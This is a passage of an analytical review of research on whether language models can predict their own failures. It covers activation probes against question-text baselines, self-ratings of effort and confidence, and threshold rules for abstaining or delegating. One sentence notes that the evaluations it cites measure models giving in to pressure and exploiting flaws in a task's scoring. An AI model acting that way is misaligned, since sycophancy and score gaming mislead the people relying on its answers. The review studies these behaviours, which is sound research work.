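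| Task and model | Activation probe | Words in the question | Question length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
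| Code, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Code, GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

On mathematics, success means a correct single answer for the three Qwen models and a correct majority vote among five answers for GPT-OSS. On code, success means that at least one of five programs is correct.

The probe usually beat both baselines on mathematics. On code, its AUROC was only about 0.05 higher than that of the baseline that used the words of the question, and for the DeepSeek model it was slightly lower. An AUROC of 0.91 on code is therefore not strong evidence of self-knowledge, because most of that performance can be achieved from the question text alone. The mathematics figures average three benchmarks, one of which has only 30 test problems, so small differences between them mean little.

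Text baselines can also match probes on factual questions. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on Qwen2.5 models to predict whether ten sampled answers would agree, not whether an answer would be correct. On factual questions, probes became informative in very early layers, but in 9 of 11 cases the words of the question predicted agreement at least as well as those early probes. Probes at the best layer averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the words, but choosing the best of 21 depths on about 100 questions inflates that lead. On school mathematics, the text baseline averaged only 0.55, compared with 0.71 for the best-layer probes.

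Ghosh and colleagues also compared a probe with stated confidence on the same 842 questions, after fitting both to outcomes. Resolution was 0.052 for the probe, 0.032 for stated confidence and 0.064 for agreement among the ten answers. For these small models, a fitted predictor therefore worked better with activations or repeated answers than with the model's own rating.

### Difficulty for people and difficulty for the model

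Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether probes detect the kind of difficulty that people experience. They used about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics competitions with difficulty scores estimated from students' results. Probes on the same activations could predict both the human scores and the model's own success rate. The rank correlations on new problems were:

| Model | Human difficulty, probe | Human difficulty, words | Model's success rate, probe | Model's success rate, words |
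|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

Probes on activations therefore predict which problems people find hard more accurately than which problems the model will fail. Part of this gap comes from the measurements. GPT-OSS had only five attempts per problem, so its success rate can take only six values, and with high reasoning it solves most problems. That leaves little variation for a probe to predict.

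Human difficulty nevertheless predicted GPT-OSS's failures less well than the probe trained on the model's own success. Lugoloobi and colleagues call the difficulty this probe predicts "model-specific", but they compare GPT-OSS with people, not with other language models. A probe on another language model's activations might predict GPT-OSS's failures equally well, so the comparison does not show that the information is specific to GPT-OSS.

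GPT-OSS also wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a similar relation in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, between the length of a model's solution and the share of other models that failed the problem. Among problems the model had solved, the rank correlation was 0.59 on school competition problems and 0.48 on a second mathematics benchmark. A long solution therefore indicates that a problem is hard for models in general, even when this model gets it right. Reports of effort may also reflect this general difficulty, which would fit the earlier finding that an outside model's difficulty ratings explain most of what effort ratings predict.

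### Using another model's activations

A direct test of self-knowledge is to give a second model the same question and training labels, and compare its predictions of the first model's success with the first model's own. *Generalized Correctness Models* did this by training Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success. When the predictors also saw the answers, Qwen predicted both models' success better than Llama did, including Llama's own. Qwen answers more of the questions correctly itself (83.5% against 78.3%), so it is presumably better at recognising wrong answers.

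In the comparison without answers, Llama's predictions about its own success were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time. Llama answers about 78% of these questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. These accuracies therefore don't show whether either model could tell which questions Llama would answer correctly.

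*Generalized Correctness Models* gives better evidence for shared difficulty in another experiment. The researchers trained one small model on the successes and failures of eight models, and separate copies on each model's record alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, the shared predictor had an AUROC of 0.890 and the specialised one had 0.857. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 0.865 and 0.811. Other models' records evidently helped predict each model's own successes and failures.

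*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests like these can hide self-knowledge because models often succeed on the same questions. Suppose models A and B have the same result on 80 of 100 questions. A probe on B's activations that predicted B's success perfectly would also be right about A on those 80, although it contained nothing specific to A. It would be wrong about A on all of the other 20, where one model succeeds and the other fails.

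The researchers therefore compared a probe on a model's own activations with the best probe on another model's activations, first on all questions and then only on those where the two models' results differed. Both probes learned from all the training questions. Training them only on disagreements would have let the outside probe learn to reverse whatever B's activations indicated about B. The differences in AUROC, with positive numbers favouring the model's own activations, were:

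| Model predicted | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, disagreements | MATH, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

On all questions, only Gemma's own activations had an advantage, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so they seem to be more informative in general. On questions where the models disagreed, every model's own activations did better on trivia, with mostly similar results on two other factual benchmarks, but had no advantage on mathematics. On factual questions, the advantage was close to zero in early layers and grew in later ones, as expected if it reflects whether the model has recalled a particular fact. Mathematics may differ because a long calculation is probably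 long for any model, while models trained on different text may remember different facts, such as birthplaces.

These results support only limited self-knowledge about facts. The paper also reports each difference as a share of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score. On trivia questions where the models differed, Gemma's advantage of 0.034 was 6.8% of that gap, which implies an AUROC of about 0.50 for the outside probe and about 0.53 for Gemma's own. Even Gemma's own activations were thus barely better than guessing on these questions. On all trivia questions, the AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.75. These figures average over all layers, and Gemma's advantage at the best layer was 0.081.

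The test also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. On these questions B succeeds only when A fails, so any information in B's activations about B's own success misleads the probe. Part of the advantage of using A's activations may come from this rather than from what they add. A user also can't select the questions where only one model succeeds in advance, because finding them requires both models' results.

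A model's self-reports may not reflect the information in its activations. It could have information about its recall in its later layers and still state 95% confidence in every answer. *Masked by Consensus* gives a reason to look for self-knowledge in familiarity ratings of factual questions, but it doesn't show that those ratings contain any.

### Predicting behaviour is different from predicting success

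The strongest claims for self-knowledge concern what a model will do, rather than whether it will be right. In *Looking Inward* (2025), Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same information could. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out that the fine-tuned model may simply be simulating its own response. That would give it an advantage over the other model without requiring any separate ability to monitor itself.

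In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) find an advantage without fine-tuning. A model predicts, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model must then guess what the first will answer for a similar patient, perhaps one who is older. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measure how much of the possible improvement the explanation provides:

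$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the second model's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30%.

The next test replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. Self-explanations produced the larger gain in all five model families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. That probably amounts to a difference of about 0.5 to 1.5 points in the second model's accuracy. Some of this advantage may come from the model's access to its own hidden reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason in hidden text, also had an advantage.

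Neither result shows that models can predict their own failures. A model that wrongly treats every patient over 60 as having heart disease could describe this rule perfectly. An observer could then predict all its answers, but would need medical knowledge to predict which ones are wrong. The model's use of the rule shows that it lacks that knowledge too. To forecast its success, a model must be able to estimate how reliable its rule is as well as describe it.

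Even for behaviour, the evidence is mixed. Across Blandfort and Pawar's nine evaluations, which include giving in to pressure and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, a model's forecasts correlated on average 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. These forecasts concern how often a model will do something across many situations, while an explanation in Mayne and colleagues' experiment concerns one answer the model has just given. A model may be able to describe the reasons for a single answer without having any record of its general habits.

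Singh and colleagues also show why a test needs a baseline that sees only the input. In an earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, and the model learned from examples to predict the group of new sentences. Simple classifiers that saw only the numerical codes for the input words did as well or better, so the model's success need not reflect awareness of its own internal state. When Singh and colleagues removed the link between the groups and the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the larger group.

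### Narrow features rated by another model

Narrow features can help even if a model has no self-knowledge, because another model can supply them. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of annotated questions called ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. A language model rates each question's demands on 18 scales, most of which run from 0 to 5 or above. Some scales cover abilities, such as logical reasoning or understanding what other people believe. Others cover knowledge in five broad fields, how unusual the question is and how much material it contains. A further score measures how hard it would be to guess the answer.

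A logic puzzle might have a demand of 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for social understanding. If a model usually fails questions that demand more than 2 in logical reasoning, it will probably fail this one, however good it is at everything else. Zhou and colleagues learn such rules from data. For each of 15 models, they fit a random forest that predicts success from the 19 numbers, using results on about 16,000 questions from 63 tasks.

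They compared this predictor with two others that use the question's text. One is a random forest on word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers. The other is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question. The average AUROCs, weighted towards the more accurate models, were:

| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
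|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

The demand ratings predicted as well as the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks and slightly better on new ones. When the researchers held out entire benchmarks, the ratings' AUROC fell to 0.75, still higher than that of the other two predictors. Fitting the random forest took four seconds per model, while fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on one graphics processor, although the random forest also needed a language model to annotate every question.

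This predictor is specific to each model but uses none of the model's self-knowledge. The demand ratings are the same for all 15 models, and the random forest differs only in what it learns from each model's results. For example, a user can learn from two models' records that one fails questions with heavy logical demands and the other fails obscure historical ones. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same demand ratings to predict failures before a model generates its answer.

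Much of the AUROC may come from separating easy kinds of question from hard ones, as with Bhattacharyya and colleagues' mixed tasks, because the questions range from simple multiple choice to advanced science. The experiment also has no comparison with the models' own ratings, so it can't show whether a model's ratings of the same demands would be more useful for predicting its own performance.

### Self-ratings against another model's ratings

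None of these experiments compares a model's narrow self-ratings with another model's ratings of the same features. Bhattacharyya and colleagues came closest by using Claude Opus 4.7's difficulty ratings, but Claude did not rate the answering model's effort, familiarity or ability.

A direct test could have two models of roughly equal ability attempt the same tasks. Each would rate its own familiarity, ability and expected effort on every task, then rate the other model's. For ratings made after the attempt, both would have to see the same answer and visible reasoning. The researchers would fit the same kind of regression to each set of ratings, using the same labelled tasks, and test each regression on new tasks of a single type.

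Such a test has to predict both models' success, because one of them may simply be a better rater. Suppose the AUROCs were:

| | A's success | B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by A | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Ratings by B | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Self-ratings have no advantage on average. A's self-ratings beat B's ratings of A by 0.03, but A's ratings of B beat B's self-ratings by the same margin. The first comparison on its own would look like self-knowledge. If B's self-ratings had scored 0.77 instead of 0.71, each model would have rated itself better than the other model rated it, by 0.03.

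A further regression would combine A's and B's ratings of A. If it predicted no better than B's ratings alone, a user could ask B instead, or whichever capable model is cheapest. Narrow questions would still help, as they do in ADeLe, but not because of A's self-knowledge. If adding A's ratings improved the prediction, the improvement would measure how much self-knowledge adds on those tasks. The results on activations suggest that A's ratings of its familiarity with particular facts are the most likely to help, and that its ratings of expected effort on mathematics are among the least likely.

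## Using the predictions to decide when to answer

A forecast of failure helps if it changes which tasks the user or the model attempts. In the main experiment on narrower ratings, each of six models rated a task and then chose whether to answer it. Only one model clearly chose better after rating effort than after rating confidence. Models often fail to act on their own ratings. A rule applied outside the model can do better, but it needs labelled results to turn the ratings into probabilities.

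### Accuracy at a given coverage

*Selective prediction* means answering only the tasks on which a score predicts success, and declining the rest or passing them on. *Coverage* is the share of tasks that the model answers, and *selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those tasks.

In the five-task example from the first section, the model stated 95%, 90% and 90% for three successes, and 90% and 85% for two failures. If it answers only the task at 95%, coverage is 20% and accuracy is 100%. Adding the three tasks at 90% raises coverage to 80% and lowers accuracy to 75%. Answering all five gives 100% coverage and 60% accuracy. These are points on the accuracy-coverage curve. A user who wants 40% coverage has to add one of the three tasks at 90% at random, because their forecasts are equal. Recalibration leaves the curve unchanged, but a narrow report that breaks the tie can raise it.

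Accuracy usually rises as coverage falls, so a model that declines more questions can look better than one that predicts its failures equally well. Selective accuracies are therefore comparable only at the same coverage.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a correct answer gains b, an error costs c and declining is worth 0. If the probability of success is p, answering is worth pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is positive when

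$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

With b = 1 and c = 4, the model should answer only if its chance of success exceeds 80%. For the log-reading function, the raw forecast of 90% is above this threshold and gives an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The recalibrated forecast of 67% and the fitted forecast of 57% are both below it, so the model should decline if it uses either one. If 67% is right, an attempt loses 0.65 on average.

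Declining to answer may also have value, for example if a colleague then takes over the task. If that value is d, the threshold for answering becomes (c + d)/(b + c). With d = 0.5, it rises from 80% to 90%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces such thresholds back to Chow's work in 1970.

A raw effort rating of 7 can't go into this rule because it isn't a probability. The user has to look up how often the model succeeded on earlier tasks with that rating. If it succeeded on 62% of them, the user would decline the new task at a threshold of 80% but answer it at 50%. Without labelled results, the user can rank tasks by effort and decline, say, the 20% with the highest ratings. That works if the user knows how many tasks a human can take over, but it doesn't show whether the remaining ones are worth attempting.

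A better forecast changes a decision only if it moves a task across the threshold. In an earlier example, two equally common kinds of task had the same confidence rating. Recalibration gave both a 75% chance of success, while a regression on several ratings gave 97% and 52%. At a threshold of 80%, a model using the recalibrated forecast declines both kinds and gains nothing. With the regression, it answers the first kind and gains an average of 0.85 per task. If an error loses only as much as a correct answer gains, the threshold is 50%. The model then answers both kinds with either method, so the regression's better forecasts add no gain.

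### Letting the model decide after rating the task

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested whether models are better at deciding when to answer if they rate the task first. They gave six models questions from the hard set and let them answer or write "ABSTAIN". In all but one condition, the model first rated its confidence, its expected effort, its ability or all three. The prompt did not state the penalty for a wrong answer, so there was no correct threshold for abstaining.

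The table gives selective accuracy for four of the models, with F1 in brackets. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong and the share of would-be errors that it declined.

| Condition | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 38.5% | 28.2% | 52.4% | 26.6% |
| May decline, no rating | 44.8% (0.39) | 32.2% (0.32) | 52.5% (0.04) | 27.4% (0.13) |
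| Rates confidence first | 45.6% (0.42) | 35.2% (0.49) | 52.8% (0.06) | 27.8% (0.18) |
| Rates effort first | 45.7% (0.43) | 39.4% (0.59) | 53.0% (0.07) | 27.0% (0.06) |
| Rates ability first | 43.5% (0.42) | 37.4% (0.56) | 52.8% (0.05) | 27.7% (0.15) |
| Rates all three first | 45.8% (0.43) | 41.5% (0.58) | 53.2% (0.05) | 29.3% (0.18) |

F1 is a poor guide here because it rewards declining too much. If Claude had declined every question, it would have avoided every error and been right to decline 71.8% of the time. Its F1 would have been 0.84, higher than any score in the table.

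The figures in the last row may also be wrong. Weighting the paper's accuracy and refusal figures for each task by the number of questions reproduces most of the table. But for Claude with all three ratings, this gives about 37% rather than the published 41.5%, and 37% would be lower than the result for effort alone. For Llama it gives about 28%, and the two published figures are identical to those for Qwen3 30B, which suggests a copying error.

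In the same task-level figures, GPT answered about 82% of the questions whether it rated confidence, effort or all three, so its accuracies can be compared directly. They differ by only 0.2 points, so the narrower ratings made no practical difference.

Claude attempted about 74% of the questions when it rated its confidence and 67% when it rated effort. It got about 700 right in both cases, so accuracy was higher with effort because almost all of the roughly 180 extra questions it declined were ones it would have failed. However, about 155 of those came from the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, where Claude gets only 4% right. A user who skipped every question from that exam and had Claude answer everything else would have had an accuracy of 38% at 69% coverage, without asking Claude for any rating. Rating effort seems mainly to have led Claude to decline a kind of task that it nearly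 always fails.

Llama declined about 6% of the questions when it gave no rating. After rating effort, it declined fewer than 3% and was slightly less accurate. Gemini declined about 2% whichever rating it gave.

### Informative ratings that models did not act on

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ranked the questions by the advance ratings themselves and ignored the models' decisions. They measured the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which compares ratings over all levels of coverage at once. If a model's overall accuracy is a, a random ranking gives an area of about a. A perfect ranking keeps accuracy at 1 until coverage reaches a, after which accuracy is a divided by coverage. The area is then

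$$a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{x}\,dx = a - a\ln a$$

For GPT, with an accuracy of 38.5%, the area can therefore range from about 0.39 for guessing to 0.75 for a perfect ranking. The results were:

| Model | Ranked by confidence | Ranked by effort | Ranked by ability | Ranked by the average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.591 | 0.575 | 0.542 | 0.616 |
| Claude | 0.517 | 0.490 | 0.494 | 0.509 |
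| DeepSeek | 0.574 | 0.569 | 0.573 | 0.620 |
| Gemini | 0.663 | 0.719 | 0.648 | 0.707 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.584 | 0.534 | 0.540 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.385 | 0.436 | 0.389 | 0.503 |

Effort alone beat confidence only for Gemini and Llama, and the two were nearly equal when averaged over the six models. Effort gave better results when measured after the attempt, perhaps because the model has to guess it beforehand.

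The plain average of the three ratings beat confidence for every model except Claude, by 0.04 on average. Neither was fitted to outcomes, so fitting can't explain the gain. The earlier plain average of seven ratings did worse than confidence, but it included pleasantness and other ratings that predict little. Some of the gain may come from averaging three answers, which gives more distinct values and fewer ties than a single answer. Llama accounts for nearly half of the total gain.

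Gemini and Llama thus answered nearly every question, even though their ratings could have identified many of their failures. Claude, by contrast, made better decisions after rating effort than after rating confidence, even though its effort ratings ranked the questions slightly worse.

### Profit when failures are costly

In Barkan and colleagues' second experiment, each model plays a software contractor who receives nine contract offers in a row. A contract pays $1 if the code passes every test and costs $1 if it doesn't, so a model that wants the highest expected profit should accept whenever its chance of success exceeds 50%. The model estimates that chance before each decision, and it can see its earlier contracts and how they turned out.

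The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models could solve and 193 that none of them could. They built all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so at each position, half the orders offered a solvable task. Accepting every task and declining every task both earn zero on average.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted far fewer contracts as it gained experience, down to about half by the fifth offer. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed near zero. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract, though their AUROC improved only slightly. All the models still forecast success rates above 50% after failing half the tasks they had attempted.

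Declining more can raise profit without better discrimination because it moves the cut-off along the same ranking. If a model accepts a share h of the solvable tasks and a share f of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per offer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}h - \tfrac{1}{2}f$$

A model that accepts everything has h = f = 1 and earns nothing. If a stricter cut-off on the same forecasts gives h = 0.7 and f = 0.4, the model earns $0.15 per offer. A user could get the same improvement by recalibrating the overall forecast and applying the threshold rule, so higher profit in such a test isn't evidence of better self-knowledge.

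The prompt also encouraged caution by telling the models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence. The choice of tasks also limits the test. Every task was solvable either by all the original models or by none of them, so a model could do well by recognising difficulty that the models share.

### Choosing between answering and delegating

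A model's choices can reveal what it knows about its own success, even if nobody asks it for a rating. Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* uses this approach, modelled on experiments with animals, in the first of its two games, the Delegate Game. The model first sees how a teammate did on similar questions. It then answers each new question or delegates it to the teammate, aiming for as many correct team answers as possible. If the teammate is right 60% of the time on every kind of question, the model should answer when its own chance of being right exceeds 60%.

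Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it had failed. After controlling for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and length, he found that many models delegated their failures more often, but the partial correlation between delegating a question and having failed it never exceeded 0.3 for any model on any of the four sets of questions. It reached nearly 0.5 when he replaced past correctness with the uncertainty in the model's token probabilities. Past correctness is a noisy measure, because when the models chose to answer a question, nearly 30% of their answers differed from those they had given in the first test.

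Visible signs of difficulty often predicted delegation at least as well as past results did. Some of these signs misled the models. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's accuracy above both its own and its teammate's, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

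As in the contract experiment, a poor cut-off can waste useful information. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know...*, an interim report on the same game, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too often. The pattern was much the same in a version without a teammate, where the model could pass instead, so misjudging the teammate doesn't explain it.

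These games avoid the problems of rating scales, but they don't show which information the model used. A model may delegate an obscure question because it doesn't recognize a name, expects to need a calculation or has a general sense of doubt. The games therefore can't show whether asking separately about familiarity or effort would improve the choice between answering and delegating.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

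Barkan and colleagues found that they could reproduce nearly all of each model's decisions about contracts by applying a cut-off to its stated probability of success. They chose the cut-off that best matched the model's decisions, and it was above 50%, which they interpret as risk aversion. Success always earned $1 and failure always lost $1, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would move the cut-off if failure became more expensive.

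Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a correct answer. Over this range, the confidence above which a model should answer rises from 9% to 99%, but the ten models kept answering almost every question. Telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

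The researchers then applied the threshold rule to the models' stated confidence themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09 for GPT-5-mini and from −0.52 to −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash. Every model's score improved, but all ten were still below the zero a model would get by declining every question. If the probabilities were calibrated, the expected score under the rule couldn't be negative, because the model would answer only when the expected gain was positive. The remaining losses therefore come from overconfidence, which a user with labelled results could reduce by recalibrating the stated confidence first.

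Moon did recalibrate first, in a test of four families of small open models at three stages of training. The prompt stated a threshold, which was the score for abstaining, while a correct answer scored 1 and an error scored 0. Adding the instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average refusal rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the refusal rate by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

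Some models ignore the stated threshold, but in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained more as the threshold rose. Its own confidence still had too little effect on whether it answered, since a one-point increase in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

For the outside rule, Moon recalibrated the models' P(True) ratings of their finished answers on labelled questions. A program then released an answer only if its recalibrated probability exceeded the threshold. The last column of the table gives the rule's advantage in points per question:

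| Threshold | Model decides: coverage | Model decides: accuracy | Outside rule: coverage | Outside rule: accuracy | Advantage of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% | 0.067 |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% | 0.004 |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% | 0.006 |

At the 50% threshold, the rule was less accurate than the models but scored clearly higher, because it answered many more questions that were worth attempting. The difference at 75% could be due to chance. When Moon compared the two methods at the same coverage, P(True) was 2 to 4 points more accurate, but those differences could also be due to chance. The rule's advantage at 50% seems to come from answering more questions rather than from choosing them better.

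Moon's rule uses a recalibrated overall judgment. No experiment yet seems to have compared it with a predictor fitted to narrow ratings when both answer the same share of questions. Such a predictor would need at least as many labelled questions, and even a rule based on one score needs a fair number. For one model, when the penalty for an error was three times the reward for a correct answer, the rule lost 0.887 per question without recalibration. It lost 0.042 after recalibration on 100 labelled questions, and gained 0.023 with 200 and 0.036 with 2,540.

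The labels also have to come from tasks similar to those where the rule will be used. When Moon recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied the rule to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure entities, the rule led to answering 29% of the questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than declining them all. Recalibrating on PopQA and applying the rule to TriviaQA made the rule too cautious, but it still beat the models' own decisions at the 50% threshold. A user who expects harder tasks than the labelled ones should therefore collect new labels before relying on the threshold.
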